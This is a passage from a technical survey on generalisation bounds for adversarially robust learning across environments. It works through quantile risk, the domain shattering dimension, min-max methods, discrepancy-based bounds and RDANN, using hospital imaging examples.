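With 100 environments and a loss such as the logistic loss, going from ten classes to 1,000 only doubles this term. For some other losses, the whole complexity is also multiplied by c. The constants are too large for practical use. With ten classes and all the other factors equal to 1, the term falls below 1 only when there are more than 20 million environments.

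In one of their applications, several very small satellites share a launch, and the task is to work out from radio measurements which satellite is which. Every launch is a new environment because its randomness affects the orbits. Engineers can simulate launches for training, so a new environment might take little more effort to produce than a new example.

The table gives the rates for the four bounds, without constants. The last column assumes that a new environment costs nothing extra.

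| Bound | Environment level | Example level | Best split of a fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and Liu | 1/√t | 1/√(tn) | n = 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1/√t, with a factor √((C − 1)/K) in the confidence term | 1/√n | n proportional to t |
| Blanchard and colleagues | 1/√t | √(ln t/n) | n close to t, up to logarithms |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | ln^{3/2}(ct)/√t | √(ln t/n) | n close to t, up to logarithms |

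## Guarantees for most environments, and how many environments they need

The bounds so far limit the average error over hospitals, but a classifier with a tolerable average can still fail completely at some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, describe a classifier with an average error of 0.25 that makes no mistakes in three quarters of environments and misclassifies every example in the rest.

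Minimising the average error can also pick the wrong hypothesis. In another of their examples, hypothesis A has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while hypothesis B has an error of zero in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. B has the lower average, 0.25. With five environments and plenty of data from each, empirical risk minimisation on the pooled data picks B whenever B has an error of 0.5 in at most two of the five, which happens half the time. With hundreds of environments it picks B almost always, so adding environments makes the outcome worse for someone who needs an error of at most 0.3 everywhere.

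A stronger guarantee limits the *bad share* of a hypothesis, which is the probability that its error in a new environment exceeds some tolerable level τ:

$$P_{D\sim p}\big[R_D(h)>\tau\big].$$

Here R_D(h) is the error without an attack. At τ = 0.3, A's bad share is zero and B's is one half.

### From the average to most environments

Li and colleagues turn a bound on the average into a bound for most environments with Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. If a random quantity has variance σ², the probability that it exceeds its mean by s or more is at most σ²/(σ² + s²). Apply this to the error of h in a new environment, set the probability to κ and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − κ over the new environment,

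$$R_D(h)\le L_p(h)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{D\sim p}\big[R_D(h)\big]}.$$

The variance is usually unknown. But a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the variance of the error is at most its mean. If A is an upper bound on the average risk, then for all but a fraction κ of environments

$$R_D(h)\le A+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,A}.$$

If A = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.05 + √(9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.72 in at least 90% of environments.

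That result is weak, and a simpler argument improves on it. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean divided by κ with probability at most κ, so the error is at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 in nine tenths of environments. Markov's inequality gives a tighter limit than the formula of Li and colleagues whenever their limit is below 1, which is the only case in which it is informative. Markov's limit A/κ equals A + (1 − κ)A/κ, and their formula replaces the last term with its square root. If their limit is below 1, that square root is also below 1, so the term itself is below 1 and smaller than its square root.

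Cantelli's inequality is useful when the variance is known to be small. The classifier in the earlier calculation about hospitals and patches had an average adversarial error of 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between hospitals. For nine tenths of hospitals, Cantelli's inequality gives an error bound of 0.29 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.44, while Markov's gives 2.9. But the standard deviation over the whole prior is hard to know. Li and colleagues warn that a low variance among the training environments doesn't guarantee a low variance among all environments. If the classifier fails badly in a tenth of hospitals, a sample of five includes none of them 59 per cent of the time, and the spread then looks misleadingly small.

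Li and colleagues also argue that the same amount of regularisation should suit both the average and the worst case, because their limit rises with A. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the best setting for the worst held-out environment was close to the best setting for the average. But their argument is about the bounds, and actual errors need not behave the same way. Hypotheses A and B, for example, rank in opposite orders on the average and the worst case.

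Deriving a guarantee for most environments from a bound on the average error also takes a very large number of environments. Suppose we want at most a tenth of environments to have an error above 0.3. To guarantee this with Markov's inequality, we need an average error of at most 0.03. In Zou and Liu's theorem, with U = 1 and δ = 0.05, the environment-level confidence term alone takes about 21,900 environments to fall to 0.03.

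Counting bad environments directly requires far fewer sampled environments. An environment is bad for a hypothesis if the hypothesis has an error above 0.3 there. If more than a tenth of all environments are bad for a hypothesis fixed in advance, the chance that none of t sampled environments is bad is less than 0.9^t, which falls below 5 per cent at t = 29. If a learner chooses among 1,000 hypotheses, the chance that at least one of them has more than a tenth of all environments bad but none in the sample is at most 1,000 × 0.9^t, which falls below 5 per cent at t = 94.

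### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make the error in most environments the training objective. The (1 − κ)-quantile of the error is

$$q_{1-\kappa}(h)=\inf\big\{v:\ P_{D\sim p}[R_D(h)\le v]\ge 1-\kappa\big\},$$

the smallest level that the error stays at or below with probability at least 1 − κ in a new environment. The learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest quantile. With κ = 0 this is the worst case, apart from environments of probability zero, and larger values of κ permit more failures.

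The choice of κ can matter a great deal. Hypothesis B has a median error (κ = 0.5) of zero, lower than A's, but A has the lower quantile for any smaller κ. For the classifier that fails completely in a quarter of environments, the quantile is 0 at κ = 0.25 and 1 at κ = 0.24. A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the remaining environments are.

In practice the learner has to estimate the quantile from t environments with n examples each. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, standard inequalities give a simple answer. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the fraction of sampled environments with an error of at most v exceeds the true probability by at most s, for all v at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated error in each environment is too low by at most u. If each statement may fail with probability δ/2, then

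$$q_{1-\kappa}(h)\le \hat q_{1-\kappa+s}(h)+u,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}},\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2t/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where q̂ is the quantile of the estimated errors in the sample. A shortage of environments therefore forces us to look at a higher quantile of the sample, and a shortage of examples adds a margin to the error itself. More examples from the same hospitals do nothing for s.

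With 100 environments of 100 examples each and δ = 0.05, s is 0.14 and u is 0.20. To bound the error in 80 per cent of environments, we take the 94th percentile of the estimated errors and add 0.20. With five environments, s is 0.61, so the inequality gives no bound on any quantile above the 39th percentile. Bounding the error in 90 per cent of environments requires 185 training environments, compared with 29 in the direct count above. The inequality is loose at high quantiles because it has to hold at every level v simultaneously.

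*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents quantile risk minimisation in a part on distribution shifts, separate from the chapters on perturbed inputs. The definition works equally well with adversarial error, and so does the inequality above, as long as the 0–1 loss is evaluated against the true worst perturbation. But a learner that minimises the quantile chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the inequality has to hold for every hypothesis in the class at once, and the bound again depends on the richness of the class.

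### The domain shattering dimension

For a finite class, we could multiply the failure probability for one hypothesis by the number of hypotheses. For infinite classes, Dwork, Hu and Shao instead use the *domain shattering dimension*, where "domain" is their term for an environment. For a fixed level τ and margin μ, a class *shatters* a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some hypothesis has error below τ − μ on every environment in one group and above τ on every environment in the other. The domain shattering dimension, written d_env here, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

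Suppose a class contains the four hypotheses in this table.

| Hypothesis | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| h₂ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| h₃ | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| h₄ | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With τ = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, these hypotheses shatter the two hospitals. A learner that has seen only hospital 1 can rule out h₃ and h₄ but cannot choose between h₁ and h₂. If the two hospitals used the same scanner and every hypothesis did equally well at both, h₂ and h₃ would not exist, so the hypotheses could not shatter the pair.

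The level τ must be the same for all environments, whereas an older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a different level for each one. The older measure would count a hospital where errors are either 0.02 or 0.15, although both are acceptable to someone who tolerates errors up to 0.3. If every hypothesis has an error of at most τ in every environment, d_env is zero and no learning is needed.

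The dimension d_env stays small when environments are similar. Suppose each hospital belongs to one of N types, and every hypothesis's error at a hospital is within μ/2 of its error on that hospital's type. Two hospitals of the same type can't both belong to a shattered set, because a hypothesis with an error below τ − μ at one has an error below τ − μ/2 on the type and therefore below τ at the other. So d_env is at most N, regardless of the number of hospitals or the richness of the hypothesis class.

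### The min-max method and its guarantee

The learner estimates the error of each hypothesis in each training environment and picks the hypothesis whose highest estimate is lowest:

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{1\le i\le t}\ \hat R_{D_i}(h).$$

This method picks B over A only if all t environments come from B's good half. With five environments, the probability of that is about 3 per cent.

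Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that every estimate is within ε of the true error, and that some hypothesis h* has an error of at most τ − μ − 2ε in almost every environment. They make no other assumption about how environments are related. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bad share of ĥ at level τ is then at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d_{env}\log^2 t+\log(1/\delta)}{t}\right).$$

The proof first shows that ĥ has a true error below τ − μ in every training environment. Across these environments, the highest estimated error of ĥ is no higher than that of h*, which is below τ − μ − ε. The true error of ĥ in each environment is less than ε above its estimate.

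To extend this to new environments, we can treat each hypothesis as a function on environments that is 1 where its error is above τ, 0 where its error is below τ − μ, and undefined in between. Such a function is called a *partial concept*, and the VC dimension of this class of partial concepts is d_env by definition. We then need to show that it is unlikely that any hypothesis is 0 in all t sampled environments but 1 on environments with total prior probability above κ.

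Like the proof of Zou and Liu's theorem, this argument uses a second sample of t environments that no learner sees. If a hypothesis has a bad share above κ and t is large compared with 1/κ, then more than κt/2 environments in the second sample are bad with probability at least one half. The argument then mixes the two samples and splits them again at random. Every bad environment has to land in the second half, which happens with probability at most 2^(−κt/2).

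We then multiply by the number of patterns of zeros and ones that the class can produce on the 2t environments. For ordinary functions, this number grows like a power of t. The gaps make the patterns harder to count, so Dwork, Hu and Shao use a lemma by Alon and colleagues, which shows that at most (2t)^{O(d_env log 2t)} ordinary functions are enough to fill the gaps. The second logarithm in the bound comes from this lemma. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for κ gives the result.

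The bad share shrinks like 1/t, up to logarithms, whereas the environment-level terms in Zou and Liu's theorem shrink like 1/√t. The faster rate comes from the assumption about h*, which ensures that the chosen hypothesis has no failures among the training environments. Having no observed failures is much stronger evidence about the true failure rate than observing 10 per cent, when the true rate could be 9 or 12 per cent. If no hypothesis does well in every environment at a given τ, the theorem doesn't apply at that τ. Raising τ doesn't change the algorithm, because τ appears only in the analysis.

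### How many environments are necessary

Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a lower bound that nearly matches. Take d_env environments that the class shatters. For each of them, D_i, construct a twin by flipping all the labels and diluting the result with a very easy environment D₀, in which every hypothesis is always right:

$$D_i'=(1-\lambda)D_0+\lambda\,(\neg D_i),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\tau-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

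Here ¬D_i is D_i with flipped labels. A hypothesis in the class with error R on D_i has error λ(1 − R) on the twin. With τ = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, λ is 2/7, so an error above 0.3 on D_i means an error below 0.2 on the twin. No predictor, even one from outside the class, can have an error below 0.22 on both.

A coin toss for each pair decides whether the original or the twin exists. The prior gives D₀ probability 1 − 4κ and spreads the remaining 4κ evenly over the pairs, so each pair has probability 4κ/d_env. Because the class shatters the originals, it contains a hypothesis with an error below 0.2 in every environment that exists. But a learner that hasn't sampled from a pair can only guess, and its guess is bad with probability at least one half. To keep its bad share below κ, the learner has to sample from at least about half of the pairs. The required number of environments is therefore at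 least of order (d_env + log(1/δ))/κ.

The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly. The upper bound is for an error of 0.3 and the lower bound for an error just under 0.22, and the lower bound adds the twins and D₀ to the original family. The logarithms also matter in practice. With d_env = 10, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound gives about 8,100 environments if its unspecified constant is set to 1, while the lower bound, whose proof has an explicit constant, gives seven. The theorem therefore describes how the required number of environments grows, but doesn't help much in deciding whether 50 hospitals are enough.

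d_env is also hard to compute, but Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that it is at most of order V log(1/μ), where V is the ordinary VC dimension. The proof replaces each environment with a finite sample. If a class shatters k environments, it contains 2^k hypotheses, any two of which differ in error by more than μ in at least one of the environments. About k/μ² well-chosen examples per environment are enough to preserve these differences, so the 2^k hypotheses all label the combined set of about k²/μ² points differently. A class of VC dimension V can label that many points in at most roughly (k²/μ²)^V ways, which limits k.

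The factor log(1/μ) is necessary. Threshold functions on the whole numbers, which predict 1 at or above some i and 0 below it, have a VC dimension of 1. If the true labels alternate between 1 and 0 along the line, moving the threshold up one step at a time alternately raises and lowers the error, which zigzags around 0.3. Dwork, Hu and Shao space the turns differently in each environment to obtain every pattern of errors above and below 0.3. Their construction shatters four environments at a margin of 0.01 and seven at a margin of 0.001.

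Any class with a finite VC dimension can therefore be learned in this sense. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is typically in the millions, and a guarantee that needs data from millions of hospitals is useless in practice. The bound is practical only when the environments are similar enough to make d_env far smaller than V.

### How many examples the hospitals must label

The min-max method needs an accurate estimate of every hypothesis's error in every environment. Uniform convergence provides this with about (V + log(t/δ))/ε² examples per environment, so the total is of order tV for a fixed accuracy. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu ask in *Rural Readiness* whether this many examples are necessary. They let an adversary choose the environments, and their learner competes with the worst hypothesis that does well on all the observed ones.

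Suppose some hypothesis has an error of at most a in every observed environment, and call a hypothesis acceptable if its error is at most b in all of them, where b is larger than a. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled examples needed in total is

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\;t\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

If a hypothesis remains acceptable when it fails in up to a fraction κ of the observed environments, the number falls to

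$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\;\frac1\kappa\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

for κ between 1/t and 1/4. The number of environments has disappeared. For a = 0.05, b = 0.15, V = 100 and 1,000 hospitals, the leading terms are 1.5 million examples under the strict rule and 30,000 if a hypothesis may fail at 5 per cent of the hospitals. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so only their ratio means much.

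In the hard case for the strict rule, each hospital has its own block of M hypotheses that fail there and do well everywhere else, and one additional hypothesis does well at every hospital. Only data from a given hospital can rule out the hypotheses in its block, so the learner needs enough examples from every hospital to tell an error of a from an error slightly above b for each of the M hypotheses. If a hypothesis may fail at a few hospitals, all of these hypotheses become acceptable, and the learner needs far less data because it no longer has to exclude them.

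The hypotheses still to be excluded fail at more than a fraction κ of the hospitals, so random checks find them quickly. One of the two algorithms that Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu propose picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of examples there and records which hypotheses have an error above (a + b)/2 on the batch. After many rounds, it returns the hypothesis recorded least often. If there are very many hospitals, most contribute no data.

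Following the strict rule takes more examples than doing well on the observed hospitals alone, which researchers call multi-distribution learning. Known methods for multi-distribution learning need only about t + V examples. About that many also suffice for unseen populations when b > 2a and the class contains the majority vote of any of its members, but most classes don't contain these votes.

A few labelled examples from the new hospital don't help in the worst case either. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that the requirement for the observed hospitals stays the same, up to constants, until the new hospital supplies about (V + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where ε is the permitted extra error. At that point a learner could train on the new hospital's data alone.

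### Consequences for sampled environments

So far an adversary has chosen the environments in this analysis. If they are independent draws from p, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove a guarantee for every hypothesis that is acceptable under the relaxed rule. With probability at least 1 − δ over the environments, its bad share at the slightly higher level b + η is at most

$$\kappa+C\big(\sqrt{\kappa\,r}+r\big),\qquad r=\frac{d_{env}\log^2(2t)+\log(2/\delta)}{t},$$

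where C is a constant and d_env is measured at level b + η with margin η/2. The proof extends the partial-concept argument from hypotheses with no failures in the sample to hypotheses with a few.

The term κ appears because the hypothesis is allowed to fail in some of the observed environments. A hypothesis that may fail at 5 per cent of the observed hospitals may well fail at 5 per cent of new ones. To reduce the share of bad environments to about ζ, we can set κ proportional to ζ and sample about d_env/ζ environments, ignoring logarithms. This takes about V/ζ labelled examples in total. The min-max method with full estimates takes about V in each environment, or V d_env/ζ in total, which is d_env times as many.

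Dividing V/ζ patches among d_env/ζ hospitals leaves about V/d_env for each. If d_env is as large as V, a constant number of patches per hospital is enough, with a constant that depends on a and b. This agrees with the variance calculation, which favoured many hospitals with few patches each when hospitals are easy to add. The lower bound by Dwork, Hu and Shao still applies to the number of hospitals. They leave open whether a predictor that adapts to unlabelled data from the new hospital would need fewer training hospitals.

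### Lower bounds on the average risk

Lower bounds also exist for the original goal of a low average risk. Gouk and colleagues study the *minimax excess risk*, which is the excess risk, averaged over training sets, of the best possible learner on the problem that is hardest for it. They compare this with their upper bound for ordinary empirical risk minimisation to see how much a better method could improve on it.

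Start with m examples from a single distribution and a class H with predictions of −1 and +1. Let r_m be the largest Rademacher complexity that H has on any m inputs. Take 2m inputs, give each a label by tossing a coin, and let the data be uniform draws from these 2m labelled points. The best hypothesis in H has an average correlation of r_{2m} with the labels. A learner restricted to H sees at most m of the points and knows nothing about the other labels, so its expected correlation is at most r_m/2. The 0–1 loss changes half as fast as the correlation, and so the excess risk is at least

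$$\tfrac12\Big(r_{2m}-\tfrac12 r_m\Big).$$

Gouk and colleagues omit the leading factor of one half when they rewrite the loss, which affects the constants but not the rate.

Gouk and colleagues bring in environments by considering two extreme kinds of prior. If there is only one environment, the learner has tn independent examples, so m = tn. If each environment consists of a single labelled input, all n examples from it are copies, so m = t. Averaging the two cases gives a lower bound of order 1/√(tn) + 1/√t, the same order as their upper bound for empirical risk minimisation. The averaging isn't needed, because the single-input case is at least as hard as the other.

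If r_m = C/√m, that case alone gives a lower bound of about 0.10 C/√t. The upper bound on the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation is C/√t + C/√(tn). With many examples per environment, the upper bound is about ten times the lower bound. These bounds allow for another method with a worst-case excess risk up to ten times smaller, but no method can improve on the rate of 1/√t.

Gouk and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform empirical risk minimisation. This conclusion holds for the worst prior, under which a hospital only ever produces one patch, which is unrealistic. They also prove a version for more similar environments, each a mixture of a common distribution with weight 1 − σ and a hard one with weight σ. The environment-level part of the lower bound then shrinks in proportion to σ but keeps its dependence on t. A method designed for a particular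 kind of variation, such as differences in stain, could still do much better on problems of that kind.

The 1/√t rate is consistent with the 1/t rate for the bad share. In the hard problem here, the labels are coin tosses and a hypothesis's error in each environment is either 0 or 1. Unless the class can fit all the labels, every hypothesis has an error of 1 in some environments, so the h* that Dwork, Hu and Shao assume doesn't exist.

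### What carries over to attacks

The theorems in this section about the domain shattering dimension and minimax risk all concern ordinary error. The claims about attacks are inferences from the theorems' proofs.

The upper bound on the bad share also holds for adversarial errors if we measure the dimension with those errors too. The partial-concept argument uses one number for each hypothesis and environment, and that number can be either the ordinary error R_D(h) or the adversarial error. Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities apply for the same reason.

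Estimating the adversarial errors is harder. The min-max method needs them to within ε for every hypothesis in each training environment. This is uniform convergence of the robust loss class on a single distribution, which Yin and colleagues study. Montasser and colleagues showed by construction that a finite VC dimension V of the hypothesis class no longer guarantees it. If the robust 0–1 losses have finite VC dimension V_B, about (V_B + log(t/δ))/ε² examples per environment suffice. When the attacker has k choices per input, V_B is at most of order V log k.

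Projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation, so the min-max method can favour hypotheses on which this approximate attack happens to fail. If the method instead uses guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss, the result for the bad share still holds as long as some hypothesis has bounds below τ − μ in every training environment.

Under attack, the ordinary VC dimension also no longer bounds d_env. In Montasser and colleagues' construction, a class of VC dimension at most 1 has robust losses that form every pattern of zeros and ones on M inputs. If each input is its own environment, the class shatters all M environments at τ = 0.5, even though one example is enough to determine an environment's adversarial error exactly. Without the attack, every hypothesis is correct on all M environments, so d_env is zero. The proof that d_env is at most of order V log(1/μ) still works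 if V_B replaces V.

The lower bound by Dwork, Hu and Shao needs more care, because flipping the labels has a different effect under attack. An ordinary hypothesis is right on exactly one of the two labels, so its errors on D and on ¬D add up to 1. If an attacker can change the prediction for some input, the attacker wins whichever label is correct. The adversarial errors therefore satisfy

$$R^B_D(h)+R^B_{\neg D}(h)=1+\nu_D(h),$$

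where ν_D(h) is the probability that the prediction of h varies within B(x). It remains true that no predictor does well on both an environment and its twin. But the hypothesis that is supposed to do well everywhere may no longer do so. With τ = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, a hypothesis with an error of 0.35 on D_i has an error of 0.19 on the twin, below the required 0.2. If its adversarial error on D_i is 0.35 and ν is 0.2, the adversarial error on the twin is 0.24. The learner then faces a problem without a good solution, and its failure proves nothing about the number of environments.

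A worst-case lower bound still holds. If B(x) contains only x, adversarial error is ordinary error, so any guarantee that covers all perturbation sets is subject to the ordinary lower bound. The same is true at a fixed radius if the inputs are far enough apart and every hypothesis is constant on each perturbation set, because ν is then zero and attacks have no effect. This argument also applies to the minimax bound of Gouk and colleagues.

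For a given class, an attack can also reduce the number of environments needed. Without an attack, the class of all functions can shatter any number of hospitals whose patches don't overlap. If an attacker may replace any input with any other, as in the earlier example, only the two constant functions can do well in any hospital. They can shatter at most one environment, so the dimension falls to at most 1. However, a hypothesis with tolerable error in every hospital then rarely exists.

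## Bounds for few environments and for shared structure

The guarantees so far are of little use with three to six training environments, because they assume only that environments are independent draws from a prior. To prove anything useful about a new hospital from five others, for example, we have to assume something about how the new one is related to them.

### Adversarial discrepancy

Zou and Liu measure how far apart two environments P and Q are by their *adversarial discrepancy*,

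$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{h\in H}\big|R^B_P(h)-R^B_Q(h)\big|.$$

The discrepancy between two environments is the largest possible difference between a single hypothesis's adversarial errors in them. The constant Δ in the repaired average-case bound was the largest discrepancy between any two environments from the prior. Discrepancy satisfies the triangle inequality and so behaves like a distance, except that it can be zero for environments that differ. For example, two hospitals that use different stains have a discrepancy of zero if every hypothesis has the same adversarial error at both.

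The discrepancy depends heavily on H. If H contains a network that can recognise the stain, that network might classify every patch from one hospital correctly, even under attack, and misclassify every patch from another. The discrepancy would then be 1, the maximum for the 0–1 loss.

### A bound for one fixed target

Let T be the environment where the model will be used. T is fixed but unknown, and it need not come from the prior. A *mixture* of the training environments takes each example from environment D_j with probability λ_j, where the weights λ_j add up to 1. Let T_P be the mixture with the smallest discrepancy from T, and let λ*_j be its weights. Theorem 3.3 of Zou and Liu states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

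$$R^B_T(h)\le \hat L^B(h)+\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^*_j\,d(\hat D_i,\hat D_j)+d(T,T_P)+4\mathcal R_{tn}(G)+2\mathcal R_n(G)+6U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{2tn}}+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16t/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here D̂_i is the sample from environment i. The first term is the average training error under attack. The double sum measures how much the training environments differ from one another, with more weight on those that resemble the target. The third term is the distance from the target to the nearest mixture. The remaining terms account for estimation from finite samples, and ℛ_n(G) is the complexity of the robust loss class on the n examples from one environment.

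Suppose a class has three hypotheses, there are two training hospitals, and we know all the adversarial errors exactly.

| Hypothesis | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New clinic | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| h₂ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| h₃ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The nearest mixture takes a quarter of its patches from hospital 1 and three quarters from hospital 2. On this mixture, the three hypotheses have errors of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, each 0.05 below the same hypothesis's error at the clinic, so the distance is 0.05. The discrepancy between the hospitals is 0.2, and the double sum is 0.1. Every hypothesis has an average training error of 0.30, so the bound is 0.45 for all three.

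Earlier bounds had the same form but did not include attacks. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, describes one that assumes covariate shift and has an extra term for the error of the best hypothesis across the target and its nearest approximation. In *MADG* (2023), Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues prove a version with margins that replaces the double sum with the largest discrepancy between any two training environments. They note that the distance to the target is zero if the target is a mixture of the training environments, and that more diverse training environments reduce this distance.

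Zou and Liu do not need to assume covariate shift or include the extra term, because their discrepancy compares errors and so takes labels into account. Measuring the distance to T would therefore require labelled data from T. The learner has no data from T in this setting, so it cannot compute the distance. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) notes the same difficulty for ordinary discrepancies.

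### The proof, and a shorter one

Let D̄ be the mixture with equal weights. By the definition of discrepancy and the triangle inequality,

$$R^B_T(h)\le R^B_{\bar D}(h)+d(T,T_P)+d(T_P,\bar D).$$

The error in a mixture is the weighted average of the errors in its parts, so

$$R^B_{T_P}(h)-R^B_{\bar D}(h)=\frac1t\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda^*_j\big(R^B_{D_j}(h)-R^B_{D_i}(h)\big).$$

Each difference on the right is at most d(D_i, D_j), which produces the double sum.

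Samples then replace the distributions in three places. Two of the replacements concern D̄ and use all tn examples, and each adds 2ℛ_tn(G) and one confidence term with coefficient 3U. The third concerns T_P, which might put all its weight on one environment with only n examples, so ℛ_n(G) appears in the bound. The logarithm of t appears because the estimate has to hold in all t environments at once.

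There is a shorter route that avoids the double sum. The error at T is at most the error in the nearest mixture plus the distance, and the error in a mixture is at most the error in its worst part. Therefore

$$R^B_T(h)\le\sum_j\lambda^*_jR^B_{D_j}(h)+d(T,T_P)\le\max_j R^B_{D_j}(h)+d(T,T_P).$$

For the three hypotheses in the table, the last expression is 0.45, 0.35 and 0.45. We could not tell them apart with the theorem, but this bound is lowest for h₂, which does equally well at both hospitals. If we knew the weights, the middle expression would give the exact error at the clinic for all three, and we would choose h₃.

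The double sum only serves to replace the unknown weights with equal weights. Because λ* is unknown, a usable version of Theorem 3.3 has to allow for every possible choice of weights, which makes it at least as large as the bound with the maximum. The bound with the maximum also has smaller estimation terms. Replacing the true errors with training errors adds only 2ℛ_n(G) + 3U√(ln(2t/δ)/2n), where ℛ_n(G) is now the largest complexity in any environment. For few environments, the theory therefore supports the min-max method, which minimises the highest training error.

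### Does the bound converge faster?

Zou and Liu offer Theorem 3.3 to improve on the 1/√t rate of their average-case theorem. With five environments of 2,000 examples each, U = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two confidence terms in Theorem 3.3 add up to about 0.22, compared with 2.03 for the average-case theorem. For Camelyon17, the figures are about 0.04 and 2.56 if we treat the patches as independent.

This improves the estimation terms only when n is much larger than t. With 100 environments of 100 examples each, the last confidence term alone is 0.68, compared with 0.44 for the environment-level term of the average-case theorem. Adding environments at a fixed n increases the last term because of the logarithm.

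More importantly, the whole bound doesn't converge to the true error. The distance d(T, T_P) doesn't depend on n or any other sample size, and the double sum converges to its value for the true discrepancies between the training environments. In the table, unlimited patches from both hospitals would leave the bound for h₃ at 0.45, although its error at the clinic is 0.30. If a network is flexible enough to be right on all the training data from one hospital and wrong on all the data from another, every pairwise discrepancy is 1 and the double sum is 1 − 1/t, or 0.8 for five hospitals.

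The theorems also bound different quantities. Theorem 3.3 bounds the error at one hospital rather than the mean error over new hospitals, and its distance term contains what we don't know about that hospital. It therefore applies even to a rural clinic that has zero probability under the prior. But if the clinic is unlike any mixture of the research hospitals, the distance is large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

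### From the theorem to RDANN

Zou and Liu use Theorem 3.3 to design a training method called robust DANN (*RDANN*), named after the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). The natural objective sums the terms a learner can influence, namely the training error, the discrepancies and a penalty on the size of the weights.

The weights λ* are unknown. Zou and Liu derive an upper limit on the double sum by noting that each weight is at most 1, but they minimise the average discrepancy over all pairs, which is t times smaller than that limit. The average equals the double sum when the nearest mixture has equal weights, but it can be smaller than the double sum for other targets.

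A bigger obstacle is that the discrepancies don't depend on h. They are suprema over the whole class, so they are constants, and no choice of hypothesis reduces them. To get round this, Zou and Liu split the network into a *feature extractor* f, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier c, which predicts the label from those numbers. Once f is fixed, the class contains only the combinations c∘f, and its discrepancies depend on f. Training can then look for an extractor that makes them small. The objective is

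$$\min_{c,f}\ \max_{c'}\ \frac1t\sum_i R^B_{\hat D_i}(c\circ f)+\alpha\,\frac{2}{t(t-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big|R^B_{\hat D_i}(c'\circ f)-R^B_{\hat D_j}(c'\circ f)\Big|+\beta\|W\|_F,$$

where ‖W‖_F measures the size of the network's weights, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The second classifier, c′, is the *discriminator*. It looks for a way of labelling the features that works much better in some environments than in others.

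Each round of training begins with several gradient steps that make the discriminator better at this. One step then changes f to reduce the training error and the discrepancy together, and another changes c to reduce the training error alone. Reducing the training error keeps f from discarding too much. An extractor that gave every image the same features would make all discrepancies zero if the hospitals had equal shares of tumour patches, but no classifier could then find the tumours.

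This use of the theorem assumes that the extractor f is chosen before seeing the data, but RDANN learns f from the same data. We can fix this by defining the complexity terms over all combinations of extractors and classifiers. The estimates then hold for every f at once, but they include the complexity of the full network.

Each pair of environments has its own worst-case classifier, so an exact calculation for five environments would need ten discriminators. Zou and Liu use one discriminator for all pairs because training many can be unstable. This gives a lower bound on the average discrepancy, and making that bound small doesn't necessarily make the average discrepancy small.

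Using one shared discriminator instead of one per pair of environments can underestimate the total discrepancy, but only by a limited factor. For the classifier that attains the largest pairwise discrepancy, d_max, each of the other t − 2 environments adds at least d_max to the sum over pairs, by the triangle inequality. The shared discriminator therefore reaches at least (t − 1)d_max, while t(t − 1)/2 separate ones reach at most t(t − 1)d_max/2. With five environments, the shared value is at least 40 per cent of the true total. If the shared value is zero, all the discrepancies are zero. These results assume a perfect discriminator, and one trained for only a few gradient steps may be far from perfect.

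The distance to the target can't be repaired in this way. It also depends on f, and no term in the objective controls it. An extractor can remove the differences between three known stains and still respond strongly to a fourth. The shorter bound shows that the discrepancies between training environments are unnecessary, so the theoretical case for aligning features rests on the hope that alignment also brings the unseen hospital closer to the training environments. In Zou and Liu's experiments, RDANN did about as well on average as AERM.

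### Robust domain adaptation

A new hospital can often supply unlabelled slides before deploying the model. *Robust domain adaptation* aims to train a model with low adversarial error on a target T, using labelled data from a source S and unlabelled inputs from T.

Unlabelled inputs can't reveal the error of a hypothesis, but they do reveal how often two hypotheses disagree. For ordinary error, a well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010) uses this:

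$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\sup_{h',h''\in H}\Big|P_S[h'\ne h'']-P_T[h'\ne h'']\Big|+\min_{g\in H}\big[R_S(g)+R_T(g)\big].$$

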